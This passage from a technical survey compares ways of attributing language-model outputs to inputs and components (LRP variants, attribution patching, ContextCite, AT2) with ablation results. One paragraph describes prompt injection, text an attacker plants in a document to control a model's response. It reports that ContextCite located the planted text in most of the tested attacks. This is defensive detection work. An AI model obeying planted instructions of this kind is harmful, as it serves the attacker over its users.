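Backup components can also form an OR with the main ones. They look weak in the intact model, just as "liked" does while "great" is still there. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore removes the main set of components for a task and then looks for others that have become important.

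These compensation experiments all remove parts of the network, but Garg and Beck provide evidence about changes to words, in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They deleted, replaced or misspelled words in questions, or added irrelevant sentences, and recorded how the vector at the last position changed. Then they moved the clean vector towards the corrupted one in steps and compared the true change in the logit with the change predicted from the gradient. This prediction relies on the same first-order estimate as gradient times input, though it doesn't give each token a score.

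A quarter of the way along, the gradient's predictions were close. At the full distance, their error was roughly four to eight times as large for questions the model now got wrong as for those it still got right.

Training on damaged text may reduce this gap. After Garg and Beck trained their small arithmetic model further on moderately corrupted sequences, it still got half the answers right with 90% of the numbers corrupted, up from 40% before. The gradient's error also fell relative to the size of the change in the vector.

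## Can one backward pass reproduce ablation scores?

Leave-one-out takes one extra run of the model per token, whereas a single backward pass scores all the tokens at once. But ordinary gradients often mispredict the result of an ablation. Several research groups have therefore changed the rules of the backward pass to bring its scores closer to ablation scores with about the same amount of compute. The best-known family of such rules is LRP.

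### How LRP divides up an output

LRP takes an output, such as the logit of the predicted class, and calls it relevance. It then passes this relevance down the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For a linear layer with inputs $x_i$ and weights $W_{ij}$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\, R_j$$

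In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron receives inputs 2 and 3 with weights 4 and −1. The inputs contribute 8 and −3, so the output is 5. If the neuron's relevance is also 5, the inputs receive relevance scores of 8 and −3. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 8, and setting the second to zero raises it by 3. In a fully linear network, LRP, leave-one-out with zeros and gradient times input therefore all agree.

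LRP was first used on image classifiers, where it scored pixels. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) applied it to a Transformer to score attention heads, so the backward pass stopped at the heads before reaching the tokens. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early Transformer versions left the feed-forward blocks out of the backward pass, so two papers that both report "LRP" may have used quite different rules.

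For a nonlinear activation function, LRP's usual rule passes the relevance through unchanged. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the whole procedure as the input multiplied by a modified gradient. This gradient replaces the slope of the activation function with its output divided by its input. At an input of −1, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU that BERT uses) outputs −0.16, so the ratio is +0.16, while the slope is −0.08. Raising the input from −1 to 0 raises the output by 0.16, which matches the ratio, whereas the slope has the wrong sign.

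### AttnLRP and CP-LRP

Attention multiplies weights by values, and the linear rule doesn't say how to divide credit between two factors. CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues published in 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. For the single head worked by hand earlier, with output $f = z \cdot w$, each context token gets

$$R_j^{\text{CP}} = \alpha_j\, v_j \cdot w$$

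This is the effect of Value Zeroing on $f$, and also gradient times input with fixed attention.

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, sends half of the relevance through the values and half through the attention weights. The second half then has to pass through the softmax to the attention scores $s_j$, using the rule

$$R(s_j) = s_j \Big( R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j \sum_k R(\alpha_k) \Big)$$

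Half of the result goes to the context token's key and half to the target token's query. Substituting one step into the next gives the context token's total:

$$R_j^{\text{Attn}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha_j\, v_j \cdot w + \tfrac{1}{4}\, s_j\, \alpha_j\, (v_j - z) \cdot w$$

These are the same two terms as in gradient times input, multiplied by a half and a quarter. The table compares both rules with attention masking on the earlier three-token head, where $f$ = 0.8. Both sets of attention scores produce the same weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

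| Token | Masking | CP-LRP | AttnLRP, scores 2.77, 1.10, 0 | AttnLRP, scores 0, −1.67, −2.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.20 | 0 | −0.44 | 0 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

CP-LRP comes close to the ablation scores for B and C but can't show that A lowers the output. AttnLRP can, but only with one of two sets of scores that make the head behave identically. The softmax rule also doesn't preserve total relevance here. With the first set of scores, the total, including the target token's share, is −0.22 instead of 0.8.

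### The order of multiplication

You et al. found another problem with AttnLRP's halving, which is that the scores depend on the order of multiplication. For example, $f = x_1x_2x_3$ equals 24 when the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If a network computes this as $(x_1x_2)x_3$, halving gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which is split again into 6 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. If the network computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ instead, $x_1$ gets 12 and the other two inputs get 6 each.

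| Score | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_3 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| LRP, computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Leave-one-out gives each input a score of 24 because setting any of them to zero brings the product to zero. These scores add up to 72, so no method whose scores must add up to the output, 24, can reproduce them exactly. Integrated Gradients gives three equal scores, so they match leave-one-out up to scale, but LRP's scores depend on how the product is bracketed, which has no effect on what the network computes.

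Edin and colleagues argue, though, that halving corrects the double counting that occurs when the same input supplies both factors. In $x_1x_2x_3$, the factors come from separate inputs, and halving moves LRP scores away from leave-one-out scores.

To measure the problem, You and colleagues trained a small attention network without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits. Without a softmax, the product of queries, keys and values can be bracketed either way, so they built two versions with the same weights and outputs (85% accuracy). AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a Pearson correlation of 0.79, while leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients both had 1.00. But giving both versions the same scores evidently doesn't make a method good at estimating ablation, since Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, lower than AttnLRP's 0.07 and −0.07.

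The result is also hard to carry over to BERT. An ordinary Transformer applies the softmax to the product of queries and keys, so that product can't be regrouped with the values. The example exposes an arbitrary choice in the rule, but it doesn't show how much error that choice causes in a trained language model.

### Agreement with leave-one-out in BERT

You and colleagues therefore compared the methods directly in two BERT classifiers, one for single film-review sentences (SST) and one for full reviews (IMDB). They computed leave-one-out scores by masking one token at a time in attention and measuring the change in the predicted class's logit. The correlations below are Pearson correlations within each text, averaged over the dataset.

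They also ran deletion tests, removing tokens from highest score to lowest, then from lowest to highest, and recording the model's output at each step. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly in the first order and slowly in the second. The table's separation columns give the difference between the two curves, and higher is better.

| Score | Correlation, SST | Separation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Separation, IMDB |
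|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does. This is a little surprising, since attention masking changes the attention weights and CP-LRP ignores those changes. You et al. blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, which relies on a first-order approximation around the current scores. Another possibility is that most of a typical token's effect runs through the values. That would fit the finding in *Whose Effect Is It?* that most of the effect of swapping an internal state remains when the attention weights are frozen.

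Even 0.52 is a modest correlation, and on IMDB the advantage almost disappears. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated words, which makes each one harder to score separately.

The near-zero figures for the other methods warrant some caution. Rollout cannot produce the negative scores that leave-one-out gives to words that count against the predicted class. The rollout formula printed by You and colleagues also omits the identity matrix for the residual connection. Ferrando and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients beat plain gradients on comprehensiveness in BERT, so its correlation of zero may be partly due to the baseline or the number of steps used in this experiment.

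Rescaling the scores could matter too. You et al. divided each text's scores by their total before correlating them. Dividing by a positive total leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged, but dividing by a negative one reverses its sign, and signed scores can have negative totals. They don't say what happened in such cases.

#### Which layers cause the disagreement

You and colleagues then switched from AttnLRP's attention rule to CP-LRP's in only some of BERT's 12 layers. These are some of their results.

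| Layers with CP-LRP's rule | Correlation, SST | Separation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Separation, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, most of the gain in correlation comes from the upper half of the network. Layer 10 alone raises the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

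The IMDB correlations don't really support this. The best correlation with leave-one-out scores, 0.30, came from changing the first seven, eight or nine layers. Changing only the last two worsened the correlation but improved the separation under deletion from 6.36 to 6.67.

You et al. acknowledge that they tested only BERT and a small linear-attention network, with one set of LRP rules, and that masking may give the model unfamiliar inputs. They don't propose a corrected rule, but they suggest treating a larger block of attention as a single unit so that the order of operations inside it no longer matters.

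### Deletion tests as a rival yardstick

On IMDB, both versions of LRP separated important from unimportant text about twice as well as leave-one-out, which is supposed to be the reference here. Redundancy is the obvious possible explanation for leave-one-out's poor result.

For the earlier review with "great" and "liked", suppose the output is 1 if at least one of those words is present, plus 0.02 if "really" is present. Leave-one-out gives "really" a score of 0.02 and the other two words 0. Removing the words one at a time from highest score to lowest leaves outputs of 1.00, 1.00 and 0, an average of 0.67. The opposite order leaves 1.02, 0.02 and 0, an average of 0.35. The separation is 0.35 − 0.67 = −0.32, so leave-one-out does worse than a random order would on average, even though each of its three scores is correct.

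Now suppose a score gives "great" and "liked" ½ of the credit each. LRP would do this if a neuron added up the evidence from both words and then capped the total. The two orders swap places, and the separation becomes +0.32. A full review repeats its verdict many times, so a method that divides the whole output among the words has an advantage in deletion tests that is unrelated to how well it predicts the effect of removing one word.

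The test also put leave-one-out at a disadvantage on IMDB. To save computation, You and colleagues removed tokens in blocks of 16, but they had measured leave-one-out one token at a time. The effect of removing a block can differ a lot from the sum of its tokens' separate effects. On SST, where they removed single tokens, the separations of leave-one-out and the two LRP methods lie between 0.78 and 0.83. Changing the rule in layer 1 alone moved the SST separation from 0.98 to 0.79, so differences this small probably mean nothing.

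In long texts, a low correlation with leave-one-out is weak evidence of error, because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing one word while keeping the rest, whereas deletion tests which words to remove together.

LRP has also done well in deletion tests on newer models. Edin and colleagues compared gradient methods in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes/no questions, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for gradient times input, 0.20 for Integrated Gradients and 0.66 for AttnLRP. Their own method, GIM, reached 0.69. It combines halving, a frozen normalisation divisor and a flattened softmax in the backward pass.

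Dropping only the halving lowered GIM's score from 0.69 to 0.45, while restoring only the ordinary softmax gradient lowered it to 0.68. At least in this case, the correction for softmax mattered far less than the correction for multiplications.

### Attribution patching

The same question about backward passes arises for activation patching, which measures a component's effect by swapping in its activation from another prompt. For example, Kramár and colleagues pair a prompt that names Barcelona and then asks for the country with the same prompt naming Beijing. Patching every component is infeasible for large models because each combination of neuron and position needs its own run. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion such combinations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

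Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all these effects from the gradient. If a component has activation $n$ on the original prompt and $n'$ on the other one, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the output being measured, the first-order Taylor estimate is

$$\hat{I}(n) = (n' - n) \cdot \nabla_n \mathcal{L}$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass to score all components at once. Apart from the sign, it is gradient times input with the other prompt's activation as the baseline instead of zero. Applied to an input token's vector, it estimates the effect of swapping that token for another.

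Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the estimate misses an important component. One is a saturated softmax, which they correct by recomputing the attention weights exactly, as described for the head worked by hand. For similar reasons, they patched each neuron after its activation function, which leaves less curvature to distort the gradient estimate.

The other situation is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 1.00 to the output directly and subtracts 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate for that part is −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

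Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero. It then sums the absolute values of the estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers, because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. With 12 layers, the example yields one estimate of 1.00 (when the later layer is dropped), ten of 0.01 and one of 0, so the score is 1.10/11 = 0.10. This score equals the true effect only by coincidence, as GradDrop is meant only to raise the component far enough up the ranking for someone to check it.

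Kramár and colleagues call the method with both corrections AtP\*. For three neurons that GradDrop had recovered, they compared the direct effect with the total effect. The ratios of direct to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit well with the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancel. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have occurred between indirect routes.

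#### How accurate is it?

Kramár and colleagues tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the negative log-probability of the correct next token as the output. They counted how many runs each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the runs for checking candidates one by one. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* was better still. It worked only somewhat less well on a pair of unrelated text passages than on carefully matched prompts. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tended to affect a component on only some prompts.

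This test tolerates inaccurate estimates as long as the important components rank near the top. An exaggerated estimate for one component leads to only one unnecessary check. The results support using attribution patching to shortlist components, but they don't show that its estimates can replace ablation scores.

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared the scores themselves. They used 100 prompts of the form "After Tom and Mary went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary", and made a second version of each by swapping the two names. As the output, they took the difference between the two names' logits. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the formula above but replaces the gradient with LRP's modified one. The table gives Pearson correlations with activation patching for five of their eight models, first for attribution patching and then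 for relevance patching.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The improvement for feed-forward outputs is large and requires no extra passes. Jafari and colleagues' gains came from treating the normalisation divisor as a constant, from the ratio rule for activation functions, and from halving in models whose feed-forward blocks multiply two signals. They did not use CP-LRP's or AttnLRP's rule for attention.

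Still, these results all come from one task with a few sentence templates. A handful of components with very large effects can also produce a high Pearson correlation. Agreement was weakest in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) shows that plain attribution patching can fail badly in a different kind of model, π0.5, which turns images and instructions into robot actions. Attribution patching scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.089 with activation patching scores, too low to distinguish from chance. Attribution patching predicted that changing direction words would have the largest positive effect of any change, but the measured effect was negative.

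### Spending more than one pass

When one gradient is inadequate, averaging several can help. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) averages the gradient at points along the path between the two activations, as Integrated Gradients does, and uses the middle of each step instead of its end. Even a single midpoint gives a better estimate than an endpoint. For $f(x) = x^3$ between 0 and 1, the true change is 1. The slope at the midpoint is 0.75, an error of −0.25. The slopes at the two ends are 0 and 3, which average 1.5, an error of 0.5, or −2 times the midpoint error. *Whose Effect Is It?* derives the same factor, to leading order, for attribution patching on mirrored sets of examples.

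*When Attribution Patching Lies*, which adds curvature to the slope, traces most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

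| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

The corrections remove nearly all of the error in the first two rows but very little in the last two. That is odd, because an exact average of the slope along the path would give the true effect. Either ten steps are far too few for these prompts, in which the researchers replaced one token with a random one, or something other than curvature contributes to the error.

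GIM did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of the 13 model and task pairs where the paper tested it. It did better in Edin and colleagues' own experiments, averaging 2.13 against 0.93 for the version of attribution patching that scores connections. Those experiments used a benchmark that keeps only the highest-scoring connections in a network and measures how much performance remains. The results probably differ because Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts at once, so it should miss the effect of changing one part alone. Similarly, LRP can do better than leave-one-out at deletion while disagreeing with it about single words.

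Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) combine the two approaches in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They found that the errors for many components have the same sign on a given prompt. Their method patches a small representative sample of neurons exactly, takes the median error and adds it to every unchecked estimate. It uses the rest of its 256 exact measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time to check only large estimates. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%, with exact measurements for only about 1% of the neurons.

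The sample has to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings. They had a similar problem when they used each attention head's typical error on earlier prompts to correct averages over new ones. The correction cut the error by 75% to 79% for factual questions in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52% for the name task in one of them. The measurements on earlier prompts had again favoured heads with large estimates.

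## Sentence-level tests in large language models

Most experiments so far removed a word or an internal activation and measured a single prediction. Work on large language models more often removes a whole sentence from a document and measures the probability of text the model wrote about that document. For instance, someone reading a model's summary of a news article may want to know which sentences in the article led to a particular claim.

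Such scores are only indirect evidence about a token's vector. The probability of a 20-token statement is the product of 20 next-token probabilities, and each depends on vectors at many positions in every layer. A sentence may matter because the model copies a name from it or because it sets the topic for what follows, and its score doesn't show which. But these studies do test whether attention and gradients predict the effects of ablation in models far larger than BERT. The main ones date from 2024 and 2025 and used open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

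### Random deletions and a linear model

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, named the task context attribution. They split the context into sentences and describe each ablation by a list $v$ with a 1 for every sentence they keep and a 0 for every sentence they delete. The output is

$$f(v) = p(R \mid C_v, Q)$$

where $Q$ is the user's question, $C_v$ is the text that remains, and $R$ is the response that the model gave to the full text. The model doesn't write a new answer to the shortened text. It only assigns a probability to the old one.

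To score one statement in a response, these tests also give the model the earlier part of the response. A context sentence can therefore get a low score if the response has already repeated its content, because the model can copy it from there.

In TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset whose contexts are whole Wikipedia articles, leave-one-out at one run per sentence takes 166 runs on average and 872 for the longest article. ContextCite uses a fixed number of runs, between 32 and 256 in the experiments:

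1. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half and compute $f(v)$.
2. Convert the result into a logit, $g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}$, which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability.
3. After all the runs, fit the linear model $b + \sum_i w_i v_i$ to the logits.
4. Use $w_i$ as the score of sentence $i$.

One of the paper's examples has 98 sentences and only 32 runs, too few to determine 98 weights by ordinary regression. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, which penalises the total size of the weights and so sets many of them to zero. This works well if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more, and they often found only a handful, even in long contexts. That threshold is low for a 20-token statement, because each token has to become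 only about 3% less likely on average.

With enough runs and no penalty, the weight of a sentence would be

$$w_i = \mathbb{E}[g(v) \mid v_i = 1] - \mathbb{E}[g(v) \mid v_i = 0]$$

The linear model's score for sentence $i$ is the average effect of keeping it when about half of the other sentences are missing, whereas leave-one-out measures its effect when all the others are present. If either of two sentences alone is enough to raise the logit from −3 to 3, leave-one-out scores each sentence 0 and the linear model scores each 3.

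### What the evaluation measures reward

Cohen-Wang and colleagues graded each method in two ways. One, the *top-$k$ log-probability drop*, is how much the log-probability of the response falls when they delete the $k$ sentences that the method ranks highest. It resembles comprehensiveness but uses logarithms.

The *linear datamodeling score* measures how well the sentences' scores predict the effects of random deletions. For each deletion, the prediction is the sum of the scores of the sentences that remain. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities of the response.

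Suppose a method gives sentences A, B and C scores of 4, 1 and 0, and the model assigns the response a probability of 0.64 when it sees all three. These are invented results for four deletions:

| Sentences kept | Predicted | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 0.60 |
| A, C | 4 | 0.50 |
| B, C | 1 | 0.02 |
| C | 0 | 0.03 |

The method gets only the order of the last two deletions wrong, so its linear datamodeling score is 0.80. Its top-1 drop is the effect of deleting A, log(0.64/0.02) = 3.47.

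Each measure favours a particular method. Leave-one-out does best on the top-1 drop by definition, and the linear datamodeling score favours ContextCite, which fits its weights to random deletions. ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out and the other baselines on both measures, but this advantage makes its linear datamodeling score less surprising.

Changing the reference can reverse the ranking of methods. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) used exact leave-one-out scores as the reference, measured by the change in the response's log-probability. Its approximations to leave-one-out were as accurate as ContextCite against this reference and used a small fraction of the compute.

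Their measure also avoids a problem with the rank correlations in the BERT experiments, which depend heavily on the order of words that hardly matter. Liu and colleagues first ran a statistical test for outliers on the leave-one-out scores. The test checks whether the largest score is too many standard deviations above the mean to belong with the rest, sets it aside if so, and repeats the check on the remaining scores. For each method that needs less computation than leave-one-out, they then measured how highly it ranked the outliers, using average precision as in the cue-alignment test and ignoring the order of the other sentences.

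Like the sentences with a cue word, prompt injections allow a check with a known answer. A prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in a document to control the model's response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and it ranked the planted text first in 90 of them. For 20 handwritten injections aimed at Phi-3-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, it ranked the injection first in 90% of cases and in the top three in all of them. The researchers report no attention or gradient scores for these attacks, so the test doesn't compare the three families.

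### Attention and gradient baselines

For that comparison, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on three main datasets: TyDi QA; HotpotQA, in which a question requires facts from several short documents; and CNN DailyMail, in which the model summarises a news article. A sentence's attention score was the attention its tokens received from the statement, averaged over all heads and layers. For the gradient score, they took the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to each of the sentence's tokens and summed the absolute values.

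Plain attention came close to ContextCite in Llama-3-8B but did poorly in Phi-3-mini. The paper plots the scores without printing their values, so the methods' ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. Liu and colleagues also found that attention's accuracy depends on the model. Measured against exact leave-one-out, attention's average precision was about 10 points higher in Qwen 2.5 72B than in Llama 3.1 70B. In Qwen, it was the only baseline with a better trade-off between accuracy and computation than their own methods.

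Attention rollout did worse than plain averaging in the ContextCite experiments, although it had done far better than raw attention in the small verb-number model. Rollout's bias towards early tokens in left-to-right models probably grows when it multiplies across 32 layers instead of 6.

Among the gradient scores, gradient times input did worse than saliency. A likely reason is that, as described earlier, in models that normalise before attention, gradient times input measures the effect of lengthening a word's vector rather than removing the word.

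Neither study is a strong test of gradient methods in general. Liu and colleagues used only saliency, and neither study included Integrated Gradients or LRP, although LRP did well in deletion tests on similar models.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on single words, using questions about short passages from the DROP dataset. It again matched or beat the baselines in Llama-3-8B, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than for sentences. The researchers suggest that a statement may depend on many separate words, or that words may depend on one another too strongly for a linear model to capture. In either case, good results for sentences wouldn't carry over to tokens, which the BERT studies scored.

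### How much the scores depend on the model

Liu and colleagues used shortcuts to reduce the computation leave-one-out requires, and these shortcuts also provide evidence about what sentence-level scores measure. The first leaves the scores unchanged apart from rounding errors. In a model that processes text from left to right, deleting sentence 30 doesn't affect the keys and values of sentences 1 to 29, so the model can reuse them. This saves about half of the computation in theory and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice.

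Another shortcut is to delete each paragraph in turn, keep the few whose deletion has the largest effect, and then score only the sentences in those paragraphs. A typical HotpotQA context has 41 sentences in 10 paragraphs. Keeping two paragraphs leaves about 8 sentences to score in a much shorter text, so the whole method takes roughly a quarter of the computation of full leave-one-out.

The shortcut rests on the assumption that the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences one at a time. In Llama 70B, the Pearson correlation between the two quantities was 0.97. This may mean that interactions between sentences are rare, but a few paragraphs with one decisive sentence each could produce a correlation this high on their own. The correlation also does not measure interactions between paragraphs. Liu and colleagues advise removing duplicate passages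 before running leave-one-out, because duplication hides each passage's effect.

One shortcut uses a small model to compute the probability of the large model's answer with and without each sentence. On HotpotQA, the resulting scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama 70B when the small model had 8 billion parameters, and 0.88 when it had 1 billion. Small models from a different family also worked, though somewhat less well.

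A model with 1 billion parameters has different layers, heads and vectors from one with 70 billion. If their leave-one-out scores nearly coincide, those scores must depend largely on the text, and above all on which sentences contain the answer. The small models matched the 70-billion-parameter model's leave-one-out scores better than many of the baselines did, including some that took far more computation. High agreement at the sentence level is therefore weak evidence of how a particular model moves information between tokens, because two models could build their vectors quite differently and still depend on the same sentence to produce the answer.

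Human judgments are consistent with this interpretation. In HotpotQA, people marked the sentences needed for each answer. When Liu and colleagues combined their shortcuts to make leave-one-out 300 times faster, its agreement with those markings fell by only about 10%.

### A learned weight for each attention head

The uneven results for attention could mean that the weights lack the necessary information or that averaging hides it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) tests this with a method called AT2. The paper starts from the observation that attention heads have different functions. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal and then lists the distances as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to exactly those three numbers in the match report, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend mostly to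 unrelated words.

AT2 gives every head its own coefficient. Let $a_{\ell h}(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the tokens of source $s$, averaged over the tokens of the statement. The score of the source is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

AT2 learns one coefficient per attention head and uses the same coefficients for every text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 heads, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients. If they are all equal, AT2 simply averages across heads.

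#### The training objective

Training uses ablation effects as the right answers:

1. Take a text, a question and a statement from the model's response.
2. Remove a random half of the context tokens by attention masking, and compute the logit of the statement's probability.
3. Do this 32 times for each text.
4. For each ablation, add up the scores $\tau(s)$ of the tokens that remain.
5. Adjust the coefficients to raise the Pearson correlation between these sums and the logits, averaged over texts.

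Pearson correlation ignores scale, so the scores only have to be right in proportion to one another. A score of 2 doesn't mean that removing the source lowers the logit by 2.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 texts, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new statement then takes less than half the time of one run. Including training, AT2 takes less computation than fitting a new linear model to 32 ablations for each statement once there are more than about 2,000 statements to score.

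An invented example with two heads and three sentences shows what the coefficients can do. Only the third sentence contains the answer. Head 1 attends mostly to an attention sink in the first sentence, and head 2 attends mostly to the answer.

| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Plain average | Coefficients −0.2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
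| Third | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The plain average ranks the first sentence highest. The learned coefficients give head 1 little weight, and its contribution subtracts the share of head 2's attention that goes to the sink.

#### Learned against plain averaging

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 texts from each of four datasets of summaries and questions. They measured the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score for both tokens and sentences. AT2 beat both plain averaging and the size of the gradient throughout. It performed about as well as a linear model fitted to many ablations of the same text, even in Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

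The learned coefficients may also explain why averaging suits some models better than others. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients cluster in the middle layers, so an average over all layers dilutes them with heads that carry little information. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are spread more evenly across the network.

So attention weights can predict ablation effects well even when their average can't. The formula for a single head helps to show what this success requires. In one layer, the direct effect of removing token $j$'s content on an output direction $w$ is approximately

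$$\sum_h \alpha_j^h \left(v_j^h W_O^h \cdot w\right)$$

AT2 keeps the attention weight $\alpha_j^h$ and replaces the bracket with a constant for each head. As with raw attention in a single head, this is exact only if every token has the same value in that direction. However, training can give little weight to heads where attention sinks break this condition. The constant also has a fixed sign, so AT2 can't represent a head through which one token makes a statement more likely and another makes it less likely.

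The result doesn't prove that the heads with large coefficients cause the output. A head could attend to the right sentence while other heads do the copying, and AT2 would still give it a large coefficient, just as a probe can decode information the model never uses. Removing the heads with the largest coefficients would test this more directly.

AT2's results do not show that attention is a better source of information than gradients, because AT2 was trained on the same kind of ablations used in the evaluation, while the gradient score had no training. A fairer comparison would use gradients taken at every layer, with a learned coefficient for each.

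### Sentences that the model wrote itself

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. They scored how much each part of the working contributed to the final response, and AT2 again beat plain averaging and gradients. The scoring treats the working as fixed text, but if one sentence had been different, the model might have written different sentences after it.

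In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared methods that handle this differently. They used DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions, called traces, averaged 144 sentences.

For *resampling*, the researchers had the model rewrite the rest of its text 100 times starting just before a sentence and 100 times starting just after it. From the first group, they kept only the runs in which the replacement sentence had a clearly different meaning, then compared the two groups' final answers. To score the sentence's effect on a later one, they compared how often each group contained a sentence with nearly the same meaning as the later one. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, writing "Count the number of 4's in the units place across all page numbers" made the later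 sentence "Starting with the 4's" more likely by 0.39.

*Attention suppression* keeps the original trace and masks attention to one whole sentence. It then measures how much the next-token probabilities change in each later sentence.

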